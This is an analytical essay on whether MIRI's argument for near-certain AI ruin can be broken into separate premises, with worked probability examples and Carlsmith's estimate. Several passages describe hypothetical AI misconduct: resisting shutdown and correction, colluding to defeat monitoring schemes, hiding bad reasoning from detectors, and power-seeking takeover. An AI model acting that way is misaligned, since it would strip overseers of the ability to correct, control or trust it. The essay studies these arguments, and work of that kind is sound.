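# Can the case for near-certain AI doom be split into separate premises? The dispute between MIRI writers and their critics

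## The 2022 list of lethal difficulties and what it means to ask for its premises

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its leading writers think advanced artificial intelligence will almost certainly kill everyone if companies keep developing it with anything like their present methods. The best-known statement of that view is a June 2022 blog post in which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 43 numbered reasons for it. Readers have since asked which of the reasons the conclusion depends on and how likely each one is. Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger have resisted the request to varying degrees, and critics complain that this makes the view impossible to test. The dispute is about the form of the argument, so a person can take either side without knowing whether AI is that dangerous.

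### The writers

According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. Within about three years he had come to think that somebody would first have to work out how to make such an AI's goals agree with human values. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, and the institute moved most of its research onto it. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on the underlying mathematics. By 2020 its leaders had grown pessimistic that their own work, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. Since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning politicians and the public, and they now call for a complete stop to AI development until somebody solves alignment.

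Yudkowsky's early blog posts on reasoning and AI gave rise to LessWrong, the community blog where the 2022 post appeared. MIRI's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a founding researcher of the alignment field. Soares, MIRI's president, was an engineer at Google and Microsoft before he joined, and MIRI's *Nate Soares* credits him as the main author of its 2015 technical research agenda. He and Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Bensinger has been at MIRI since 2013 and, according to MIRI's *Rob Bensinger*, works in communications. He has written several explanations of the view for outsiders.

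### The list

Yudkowsky published the post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on 5 June 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the intellectual work humans do across fields. Ruin means that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

Yudkowsky opens by admitting that he has several times tried and failed to write a well-organised list of reasons why AGI will kill people. He says readers have different ideas about why humanity would survive, so each wants a different key point dealt with first, and some get loudly upset when he starts somewhere else. He gave up and published what he calls "a poorly organized list of individual rants", because the alternative was to publish nothing.

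People on both sides of the later dispute could cite this passage in support of their view. In it, he reports that no order suited all his readers at once, and that he is not particularly happy with the result. He does not claim that his case has no order, or that nobody could put it in one. Nor does he make the stronger claim that dividing the case into premises would misrepresent the reasoning behind it.

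Yudkowsky then makes three preliminary points, numbered −3, −2 and −1, and the last two define his conclusion. In point −2 he sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks people are not on course to get any significant chance of survivors. In point −1 he denies that the problem is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he expects them to fail in the time they have and on the first attempt that counts, so a proof that alignment is possible would not refute his conclusion.

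In point −3, Yudkowsky assumes that the reader already knows and accepts two older ideas. Orthogonality is the idea that high intelligence can go with practically any goal, so a very clever AI need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to want the same means, such as resources, continued existence and freedom from interference. The conclusion seems to need something like both. If clever AIs were kind by nature, or if most goals gave an AI no reason to harm people, the rest of the list would lose most of its force. Yet neither idea has its own item among the 43, because Yudkowsky treats both as settled in the introduction. A reader who looks for the premises only in the numbered items will therefore miss two of the likeliest candidates.

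The numbered items fall into three sections. Section A (items 1 to 9) is about why the problem is lethal and why nobody can avoid it by building only weak systems or by declining to build. Section B (items 10 to 36) is much the longest and covers the technical obstacles. Its four parts deal with the leap from safe training conditions to dangerous ones, with getting the right goals into a system, with seeing what goes on inside it, and with assorted schemes that Yudkowsky thinks unworkable. Section C (items 37 to 43) concerns the people who work on AI safety and the state of their field. These six items show the range:

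- Item 3: people have to get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level kills everybody and leaves nobody to try again.
- Item 10: developers can train an AI only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, so whatever good behaviour they instil must carry over to dangerous conditions very unlike those of its training.
- Item 23: an AI that reasons about how to reach its goals will tend to resist correction and shutdown, since it can achieve almost nothing once it is off, and MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would put up with this.
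- Item 27: developers who train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts get, in part, better thoughts and, in part, bad thoughts that are harder to detect.
- Item 35: a plan to have several AIs keep watch on one another stops working once they are able to strike bargains among themselves.
- Item 38: the field of AI safety is not making real progress and could not recognise real progress if it happened.

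These claims are of very different kinds. Item 27 is about what a training method does, and one can imagine an experiment on it. Item 35 is a prediction about how beings that do not yet exist will behave, and item 38 is a judgment about a profession. Item 39, in Section C, is about Yudkowsky himself. He writes that he worked all this out without anyone prompting him, and that he has trouble feeling hopeful about people who needed to hear the argument first.

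Just before item 1, he describes the items as true things one could say against the various false things people believe about why AGI would be survivable. The list is therefore a collection of replies. A reply to a hope matters most to someone who has that hope, so a reader who never supposed that rival AIs would police each other loses little by skipping item 35. But everyone who relies on an argument has to accept its premises, whatever they hoped beforehand. This difference is much of the reason the premises are hard to find.

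Yudkowsky also grants in item 41 that "it's guaranteed that some of my analysis is mistaken," and adds that correcting the mistakes would not necessarily make the outlook more hopeful. This is an ordinary and honest admission for a list of 43 claims, but he does not say there which mistakes would leave his conclusion standing and which might overturn it.

Yudkowsky gives some hints about which items his case depends on. In item 3 he locates "practically all of the real lethality" in the need to succeed on the first critical try, and in item 10 he attributes a huge amount of it to the leap from safe training to dangerous use. The edition on MIRI's website, last updated on 21 May 2025, offers more evidence. It replaces the 2022 apology with a basic argument, which Yudkowsky calls "extremely simple", that people are likely to build AIs far smarter than themselves soon and that this seems very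 dangerous. The rest of the essay is meant to support the second claim. He now introduces orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment at the start, as the sources of the danger, whereas in 2022 he took the first two for granted. Section C has lost its item numbers and most of its contents, including the remarks about his unprompted insight and a discussion of whether large payments could turn celebrated scientists into alignment researchers. The cuts suggest that the case can do without those passages, though he may have made them for reasons of tone.

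### What a request for premises is a request for

Readers have been reorganising the list almost since it appeared. One of them found it longer and less organised than he would like, so he wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which rearranges its points under new headings. Bensinger had been sending people to the list but came to think that it focused on open technical problems at the expense of the basics, so he offered ten points of his own in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*.

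The philosopher David Chalmers sharpened the dispute in 2023 by asking for a canonical source for the argument, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, quotes this request and tries to meet it. Chalmers had also put the request to Yudkowsky on Twitter. Jonathan Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, quotes Chalmers from that exchange, "I'm still unclear on how it all fits together into an argument". Chalmers could see many relevant considerations but no clear central chain. Erhardt's impression was that the two men had partly talked past each other.

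An argument's premises are the claims it starts from, which together are supposed to imply its conclusion. Philosophers like to have premises written out so that they can check separately whether the conclusion follows from them and whether they are true. A list of considerations does not allow this. Someone may agree with 40 of the 43 items and still not know whether to believe the conclusion, because the list does not show whether the conclusion depends on the other three.

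People who ask for premises want to know which claims the conclusion needs and how likely each one is, so that they can judge whether the support justifies a conclusion as strong as near-certain ruin. They also want to know which claims are worth arguing against. A critic with a good argument against item 35 doesn't want to spend a month developing it and then learn that MIRI's writers would be just as pessimistic without that item.

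The second of these wishes calls for some care, because the probability of a claim often depends on what else one supposes. A conditional probability is the probability of a claim supposing that certain other claims are true. In item 15, for example, Yudkowsky thinks that a sharp jump in an AI's abilities is likely, and that after such a jump many alignment problems would probably show up at about the same time. If the AI's abilities instead grew slowly and steadily, the probability of the problems arriving together might be quite different. Someone who quotes a single figure without mentioning the supposition leaves out something the listener needs.

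Gioino reports that Soares gives better-than-even odds that humanity does not have another ten years, which shows the same thing on a larger scale. The title of Soares's book is a conditional claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. The ten-year odds also have to allow for the chance that nobody builds such an AI in that time, or that governments prevent it. A person could consistently be almost certain of the conditional claim and only somewhat confident of the ten-year forecast.

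### Two shapes of argument

How separate probabilities combine depends on the shape of the argument. In a conjunctive argument the conclusion needs every one of its premises to be true. Suppose that there are five, that all five together would be enough, and that each has a probability of 80%. If the five are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others, the probability that all hold is

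0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

Someone who finds each step quite believable should then think the conclusion more likely false than true. A short essay, *The basic case for doom*, makes an argument of this kind in four steps: people will build superintelligent AI, it will be an agent with long-term goals, they will fail to align it, and an unaligned agent of that kind will kill everyone or do something about as bad. The author asks readers to suppose that each step has a probability of 50%, which gives the conclusion a probability of about 6%.

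In a disjunctive argument, the conclusion follows if any one of several claims is true. Suppose there are five independent dangers, each with a 50% probability and each enough by itself to cause ruin. Humanity survives only by escaping all five, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the probability of ruin is about 97%. Someone who accepted these numbers could be nearly sure of ruin without being sure of any particular danger.

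How the claims combine matters more than the individual numbers. Five claims at 50% each yield a 97% chance of ruin if any one of them would be enough, and a 3% chance if ruin requires them all. Two people could agree on the probability of each claim and still reach opposite extremes because one thinks all five things must go right for people to live and the other thinks all five must go wrong for people to die.

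The list contains both disjunctive and conjunctive arguments. In item 3, Yudkowsky names five sorts of AI that would already be dangerous, such as one that can improve itself far enough or one that can treat people as machinery to be manipulated, and any one of them would be enough. In item 24, he describes two ways to attempt alignment, which are to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, or to build one that doesn't share human wants but accepts correction. He thinks each is unworkable for its own reasons. His pessimism depends on both claims, since developers would be safe if either approach worked. An accurate diagram of the whole list would have to include both kinds of argument, and nobody can multiply or add probabilities until they know how the items are related.

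These sums also depend heavily on the assumption that the premises are independent. When claims depend on one another, the probability that all of them are true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later claim given all those before it. Suppose that the first of the five premises has a probability of 80% and that each later one has a probability of 95% given the truth of those before it. The product is about 65%, twice the earlier result, although each premise taken alone may still have a probability of 80%. If the five premises could only be true together or false together, the result would be 80%.

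In a disjunctive argument, dependence instead lowers the probability of the conclusion. If five dangers are each 50% likely and each sufficient for ruin, the chance of ruin is about 97% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always occur together. Any estimate of the chance of ruin based on the list therefore depends on how closely its items are linked. MIRI's writers use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many required stages and multiplying moderate probabilities until the result is too low.

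The argument's shape also determines what a successful objection achieves. In the independent conjunctive example, a critic who lowers one premise from 80% to 20% lowers the conclusion from 33% to about 8%. In the disjunctive example, a critic who completely refutes one of the five dangers lowers the chance of ruin only from 97% to 94%, and would have to go on to the next. Even in the conjunctive case, refuting a premise removes one ground for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, because authors often write down premises that their particular argument needs, although the conclusion could be true for some other reason. If AIs never became agents with long-term goals, for example, the four-step case in *The basic case for doom* would fail, but AI might still be disastrous for people in some way that the four steps leave out.

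A crux is a belief that a person could not change their mind about without also changing their mind about the conclusion. Unlike a premise, it belongs to a person rather than an argument, so two people who accept the same argument may have different cruxes. Critics often most want Yudkowsky or Soares to say which beliefs they would have to give up to become less pessimistic.

### The two positions

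Bensinger gave Chalmers a version of the MIRI writers' answer to all this. He wrote that people expect ruin because many lines of evidence have shifted their probabilities, not because of a "crisp deductive argument", by which he means one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. The observations that weighed most, he added, differ from person to person and are hard to draw out accurately. He still offered an argument with five premises to organise discussion, but called it artificial in the title. Yudkowsky and Soares have come closer to claiming that the items express one underlying picture, which a reader either grasps as a whole or doesn't. On this view, listing premises with a probability for each misrepresents the case, because it treats evidence as steps in a chain and connected claims as separate, and invites a calculation that nobody who holds the view ever did.

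Critics argue that refusing to split the case into premises shields it from criticism. Defenders can answer an argument against any item on the list by saying that the item was never essential, and they can answer a request for the essential items by saying that the view does not divide that way. Someone can hold such a view sincerely and still have made it immune to argument and, some critics add, to any observation.

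## The claim that the list expresses a single model

Anyone who says that Yudkowsky's items should not be scored one by one needs to explain what connects them. The simplest explanation is that all 43 come from a single model of how powerful minds work, so readers should judge the model rather than the individual items. None of MIRI's writers seems to have said this explicitly about the list. The claim is reconstructed from remarks that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger made at different times and for different purposes, and those remarks are not entirely consistent.

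### What the three writers have said

Yudkowsky came closest to this claim in 2021, the year before he published the list, in a series of online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. In the second conversation, they discussed two of Yudkowsky's older ideas. One is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The other is what he calls consequentialism, which is choosing actions by searching for ones that lead to a particular outcome. Yudkowsky said he saw little connection between the two, except that both belonged to "the connected fabric of a coherent worldview about cognition". This is a mild claim of unity, and his main point in the sentence was how different the two ideas are.

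He also objects when other people say what is central to his view. At the top of Ngo and Yudkowsky's first conversation, from September 2021, he asks readers not to summarise it by naming his main idea or key point. He explains that people have different sticking points, and that he spends his time on whatever the other person is stuck on. In earlier years that was orthogonality, or instrumental convergence, or whether superintelligence was possible at all. So readers can't tell which claims his case rests on from how long he argues for each. The same presumably applies to the list, which he wrote as replies to hopes he had come across.

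In the comments under the list, Yudkowsky granted that it was incomplete. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had matched some of its items to earlier writing, and Yudkowsky invited him to add missing difficulties. Hubinger added five. One was that nobody can verify that a model is safe without access to its training process, however good the tools for looking inside the model. Yudkowsky replied that he had, to a noticeable extent, been trying to list more central difficulties than those. He evidently thinks some difficulties matter more than others, although he didn't say what his were central to.

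Seven weeks after the list appeared, Soares (2022) described it differently in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He says that he mostly agrees with the list and that it has a "very disjunctive character". He offers what he calls a toy model of his reasons for putting the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He says his real models are subtler, take in more factors and are "less articulate".

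Bensinger's reply to Chalmers, that people expect ruin because of many lines of evidence, seems nearly the opposite of deriving everything from one model. A detective who has fingerprints, a motive and a witness can lose the witness and still have a case, because the three kinds of evidence come from different places. But Bensinger also notes in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that many of his supporting arguments bear on several of his premises at once, so his choice of where to put each one is partly arbitrary. His reply is compatible with a single model if the evidence supports the model and the model in turn supports the items on the list. The many lines of evidence would then be reasons to believe the model, and would not support each item separately.

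Put together, the remarks suggest an argument in four steps:

1. The items come from one picture of powerful minds.
2. Belief in them should therefore rise and fall together.
3. Rejecting one item therefore leaves the rest standing.
4. Scoring the items singly therefore misjudges the whole.

This is a common-source argument, meaning one whose many claims all derive from a single underlying picture.

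### Which items come from the picture

The model needs definite content to support any conclusion. Judging by the conversations with Ngo and the more theoretical items on the list, the model is roughly that solving hard problems means searching for actions that bring about a result, and that the same kind of mental machinery does this whether the problem is a proof, a machine or a person to be persuaded. Yudkowsky's example, in item 8 of the list and in the first conversation with Ngo, is a system trained to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones whether or not anybody wanted that.

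Several items follow from this, or at least depend heavily on it. In item 22 Yudkowsky claims that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated minds work, and that no comparable core exists for alignment. In item 21 he argues that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal that looked right during training. Item 23, on resistance to shutdown, uses the same idea of a mind that searches for ways to reach its goals. If intelligence turned out to be a set of separate skills that each needed its own training, all three claims would weaken together. Developers might then build an excellent theorem-prover that never acquired the habit of pursuing goals in the world.

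Other items have little to do with what minds are like. Item 4 is that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. That is a claim about hardware and competition. Part of item 20 is that human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the errors too, as any learner would. Item 25 is that nobody knows what is going on inside the huge tables of numbers that make up a modern AI, which is as true of a harmless system as of a deadly one. The items in Section C are about the habits of researchers.

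The claim that all 43 items come from one picture is false as it stands. It is more plausible that the picture explains why Yudkowsky calls the other items lethalities, even where the facts behind them hold without it. Errors by human raters, for example, would be an ordinary engineering nuisance if the systems learning from them were weak or easy to correct, but could be fatal if those systems were powerful goal-seekers that resisted correction.

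Critics can attack a picture of this kind directly, and at least one did so in a comment on the list. Matthew Barnett wrote that he was not rebutting any particular item but explaining why some people reject the conclusion. One of his reasons was that raw intelligence is not the main reason humans are so much more powerful than chimpanzees. Humans were weak hunter-gatherers for a long time before accumulated technology, knowledge and culture made them powerful. The first AGIs will arrive in a world where people already share knowledge and coordinate, so he expects the gap in power between AGIs and humans to be much smaller, at least at first. If he is right, an AGI that resisted shutdown might be a serious problem without ending humanity, and he would have weakened much of the list without disputing item 23.

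Yudkowsky's claim that the abilities of a mind are closely connected is harder to assess. He told Ngo that people who lack a deep theory of intelligence will predictably imagine abilities as more separate than they are. As evidence, he cited his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to need a lot of training in each domain, but OpenAI's language model GPT-3 later generalised widely from a simple design. Ngo replied that ignorance also has the opposite effect, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of separate brain areas for sight and hearing would assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

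A person may see the many difficulties on the list as one because they understand what the difficulties share, or because they don't know enough detail to tell them apart, and the two may feel much the same to them. Yudkowsky said in the second conversation that he learned a lot of what he knows by using deep generalisations, before he ever tried to argue for it, and that trying to convey the real source felt doomed. This may accurately describe how he learned it, but other people can't tell from it which of the two is true of him.

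### Five dangers with one source

To see how a shared source would affect the probability of ruin, suppose that five dangers, each enough by itself to cause ruin, all depend on one model that has a 70% chance of being true. Each danger is real with probability 95% if the model is true and 10% if it is false. Once we know whether the model is true, the dangers are independent of one another. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody at MIRI has proposed them.

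The probability of any one danger is then

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.695, or about 70%.

Someone who knew only this figure, and who assumed that the five were independent, would multiply. The chance that all five are real would come out at 0.695⁵, about 16%, and the chance that at least one is real at 1 − 0.305⁵, about 99.7%. The correct sums keep the two cases apart:

All five: 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.54

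At least one: 1 − (0.7 × 0.05⁵ + 0.3 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.82

| | All five are real | At least one is real |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 16% | 99.7% |
| With a common source | 54% | 82% |

MIRI's writers would favor the first column. There, a critic who says that ruin needs five things to be true and multiplies five probabilities of about 70% gets less than a third of the right figure, because the five things share a common source and tend to be true together.

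The second column is less favorable to them. Pessimists who call ruin overdetermined mean that it has several causes, each sufficient, so removing one or two would not help. Humanity's chance of escaping all five dangers is about one in 400 if the dangers are independent, but almost one in five if they have a common source. With a common source, the chance is about one in three million if the picture is true and 59% if it is false, so practically all of the hope comes from the possibility that the picture is wrong. A single error in the picture can remove every reason on the list at once.

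A pessimist also can't recover the lost certainty by adding more dangers to the case where the picture is true, because ruin is already almost certain there. To be nearly certain of ruin, a pessimist must be almost as certain of the picture. With these numbers, the picture must be about 83% likely for ruin to be 90% likely, and about 98% likely for ruin to be 99% likely.

A pessimist could get round this by raising the chance of ruin if the picture is false. If each of the five dangers were still 50% likely in that case, the chance of at least one would be about 97%, and about 99% overall. Ruin would then be overdetermined, but most of the argument's force would come from dangers that do not depend on the picture, and the pessimist would have to defend those on other grounds.

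The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes an error that mirrors the multiple-stage fallacy. If someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many possible routes to an event and then combines the estimates, the event will look almost certain. Suppose the list does not express a single model, and someone wrongly treats its 43 items as separate dangers that could each cause ruin. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one causes ruin is 58%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 99%. Hardly anyone could defend 10% over 2% for such an item by introspection. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation and simply say that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit. It also says that the criticism applies only to someone who has in fact overestimated the parts.

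### What happens when one item fails

The example shows a flaw in the four-step argument. If belief in the items rises and falls together, rejecting one must also lower belief in the others.

Suppose that a critic shows conclusively that one of the five dangers is not real. That would be very surprising if the picture were true, and quite ordinary if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the picture's probability falls to

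0.7 × 0.05 ÷ 0.305 ≈ 0.11.

Disproving one danger lowers the probability of each of the other four from about 70% to about 20%, and the chance that at least one of them is real is then 42%. If the dangers were independent, the other four would stay at about 70% each, with a 99% chance that at least one is real. The common source can also strengthen the pessimist's case, because proof that one danger is real would raise each of the others to about 91%.

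A defender of the list can say that refuting an item changes little, or that the items express one picture, but it is very hard to say both about the same item. Refuting an item can change little if it is only loosely connected to the picture. Suppose the picture has a 70% chance of being true, and an item has a 60% chance of being true if the picture is true and a 50% chance if the picture is false. Refuting the item would lower the picture's probability only to 65%. But proving it would raise that probability only to 74%, so the item was never much of a reason to believe the picture.

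This suggests sorting the items instead of making one claim about all of them. Item 40, in which Yudkowsky doubts that celebrated scientists from other fields would do great alignment work for large salaries, could fail without affecting anything he thinks about minds, whereas item 22 could not. The reason an item fails also matters. If somebody found the formula MIRI could not find for an agent that tolerates being shut down, Yudkowsky could say that a brilliant person had solved a hard problem, which he has always thought possible in principle. If instead ordinary training kept producing highly capable agents with no tendency to resist shutdown, that would count against his view of minds.

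Something like this had happened to one of Yudkowsky's ideas before he wrote the list. In his debate with Hanson, which began around 2008, he argued that recursive self-improvement would let AI become far more capable very quickly. Advances in deep learning then made AI powerful without self-improvement, largely by training big neural networks with a great deal of data and computing power. Ngo asked whether this should make Yudkowsky less confident in his consequentialism argument. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement was still true of its own subject, but that other things were also true and had happened first.

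Ngo gave a good answer. He said that getting from an idea about minds to extinction requires the further premise that nothing else will make the idea much less relevant. If a surprising revolution is likely, that premise is harder to believe, even if nobody can say which revolution it will be. Yudkowsky accepted that people should learn to state such premises explicitly. He also said that if he was wrong about other things, he was plausibly wrong in similar ways.

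Yudkowsky could fairly say that the episode had not refuted his idea of what self-improvement would do, but it did refute an expectation about the order of events. He had told Ngo in their first conversation that much of his concern was about what happens first, and the list is likewise a forecast of what people will manage to do in the time available. A mistake about order could therefore weaken the list, and by his own account his mistakes may be correlated.

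### Scoring the items one at a time

Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team scored the list item by item. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives their anonymous comments and shows how much they agreed with each argument. They wanted to find out which arguments worried them most and what the arguments implied for their own work, and separate scores are useful for that.

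The common-source argument is correct that separate scores can't give the probability of the conclusion. In the example, every danger scores about 70% whether or not the five share a source, but the chance that all five are real is 16% if they don't and 54% if they do. A scorer could fix this by giving a probability that the picture is true, and then two probabilities for each item, one assuming the picture is true and one assuming it is false. This is possible even if the list expresses a unified view, though it is less clear that anyone could give those numbers credibly.

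The DeepMind scores don't show whether people who accept one item tend to accept the others. The team sorted each row from agreement to disagreement, so a reader can't follow one person's answers from row to row. Even a strong correlation would show only that people hold these beliefs together, perhaps because the beliefs have a common source or because the people had read the same blog posts.

Soares gives a reason to distrust item scores from specialists in particular. He thinks many hopeful people see that their own field is doing badly but assume that the others are doing better. For example, technical people know that the technical work is going badly but suppose that the policy work is going well, while policy people suppose the technical work is going well. If he is right, asking each person to score every item would add a good deal of misplaced optimism to the results. He offers this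 as an impression, without data.

### Holding both descriptions at once

Someone can consistently say that the case for doom is disjunctive and that it expresses one model. Suppose a ship's whole hull was made from one bad batch of steel. It could crack in any of a hundred places, and any crack would sink it, so the case for expecting it to sink is disjunctive. But all hundred reasons depend on the steel being bad, and they disappear together if it turns out to be sound. An engineer who is 99.9% sure that a ship with bad steel would sink should be no surer than that about this ship, and considerably less sure if the laboratory report on the steel was doubtful.

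Soares's post is the best defence of the disjunctive half. He wrote it because people kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely series of events. He thinks they have it backwards, because survival requires many things to go right. He sorts these things into three groups and doesn't claim that any group is complete.

Survival depends partly on the state of the world. There must be some way to use an early AGI to stop other people from destroying the world, and at least one leading organisation must know about it, accept it, and have enough time. This very likely requires either a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly. Governments must not get in the way. The technical work must also succeed. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must do much of the work without an AGI to study, unless the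 world holds off from deploying a misaligned one until they finish. The organisation that builds AGI first must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, listen to staff who see danger signs, and neither split up nor leak its technology.

Saying that ruin is disjunctive is logically equivalent to saying that survival is conjunctive, so the new wording adds no evidence. But the contents of Soares's list make it plausible that survival has more requirements than ruin. He also acknowledges two weaknesses in the list.

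Some requirements trade off against each other. A good enough technical solution, for example, might remove the need for well-run teams or worldwide coordination. If two independent conditions each have a 20% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 4% if it needs both and 36% if either is enough. Soares concedes that because of such trade-offs the factors "aren't totally disjunctive", but he doesn't say how many of them are alternatives.

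Soares, who had accused other people of the multiple-stage fallacy, also raises the objection that he is committing the reverse of it by multiplying low chances of success. He agrees that the chances are correlated, mainly through humanity's general level of competence. He therefore accepts that the chance of survival is greater than the product, and that listing more problems can't push it below the chance that he has misjudged how competent humanity will be. He thinks such a misjudgment is unlikely, citing the American government's early handling of COVID, when it blocked private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

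A second invented example illustrates the effect of this concession. Suppose survival requires five things. Each has a 20% chance if humanity performs as usual and a 90% chance if it becomes far more competent, which has a 10% probability. Each requirement then has a 27% chance overall, and multiplying the five gives a survival probability of about 0.14%. The correct figure, which accounts for the correlation, is about 5.9%, roughly forty times higher. The probability of ruin is still about 94%, consistent with Soares's stated view. His conclusion can survive the correlation, but it now depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate and very little on the five requirements.

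This common source differs from Yudkowsky's picture of minds. Soares's requirements are mostly about people, and he says his model assumes there is a real alignment problem to face under time pressure. If the picture of minds is wrong in a way that makes alignment easy, many of Soares's requirements are met or no longer needed. So his post cannot answer the question left open in the five-danger example, which was how likely ruin would be if the picture were false. It supports high odds of ruin only if alignment is hard for some reason. Soares allows some chance that his whole model is "way off-base". Since he puts the chance of ruin above 90%, the chance that people survive because the model is wrong, plus the chance that they survive in any other way, must be less than 10%.

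A commenter on the post, titotal, also pointed out that Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Bensinger replied that evolution never selected human brains for science, so engineers who optimise for it deliberately should be able to do far better. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that needed about three days of practice against itself to overtake 2,500 years of human study of the game. He then asked whether titotal disputed these points or disputed that they were enough. Once titotal had identified the missing premise, Bensinger stated it, argued for it separately and asked where the disagreement lay, which is what people who want premises would like MIRI's writers to do.

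In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger says a closely related claim, that AGI could quickly outperform humans at science, also has "a disjunctive character" because machines have many different advantages. For example, they can use more computing power, and engineers can tune them for a task directly. But if Barnett is right that human power came mostly from accumulated culture, all of these advantages would matter less. There may be several ways for an AI to become much better at science than people, but the case for doom also needs the claim that being much better at science is enough to win.

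The case therefore requires three main claims to be true together, though each could be true for any of several reasons. For ruin to happen as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, alignment has to be very hard, a misaligned AGI has to be able to defeat humanity, and people have to fail to respond adequately. If someone gave each of these a probability of 90% and treated them as independent, they would get 73%, well short of near-certainty. Soares has objected to a similar calculation by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith.

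## Multiplying premises: Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's objection

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each one a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. He was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, and had done much of what Chalmers would ask Yudkowsky to do two years later. Soares thought the figure was far too low, partly because of the multiplying.

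### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world accurately enough to represent what they would gain by getting and keeping power over people. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

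The table gives his premises short names. The first column of figures is his, and the other two follow from it by multiplication.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Chance that all premises so far are true | Chance of catastrophe if all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 8% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
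| Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| Damage: some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| Catastrophe: that loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

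Each probability in the first column is conditional on the premises above it, so Carlsmith is not treating the premises as independent. The 80% for incentives, for example, is the chance that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems if people can build them. His doubt there is mainly that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead. On difficulty, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, whatever the circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many failures before deployment. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and that the world might respond effectively after a disaster on that scale.

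He treats the total as very rough. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without saying which premises had changed.

Carlsmith's report itself lists three versions of the objection to his method. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, so they treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false, which makes his 5% a lower bound. He replies that using very few premises can hide how much an argument requires, and that a bias in one method of estimating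 doesn't show that another method is better. As a partial check, he added an appendix with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%.

On 28 April 2021, Carlsmith used an online forum to invite comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith 2021). The first objection from MIRI came within two days, when Bensinger replied that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there will be none. The world looked to him to be heading for catastrophe unless some exciting surprise intervened. If that was right, he said, careful study shouldn't end in 94% confidence of the opposite, and such a result would suggest a mistake in the method. He guessed that the mistake was the multiple-stage fallacy.

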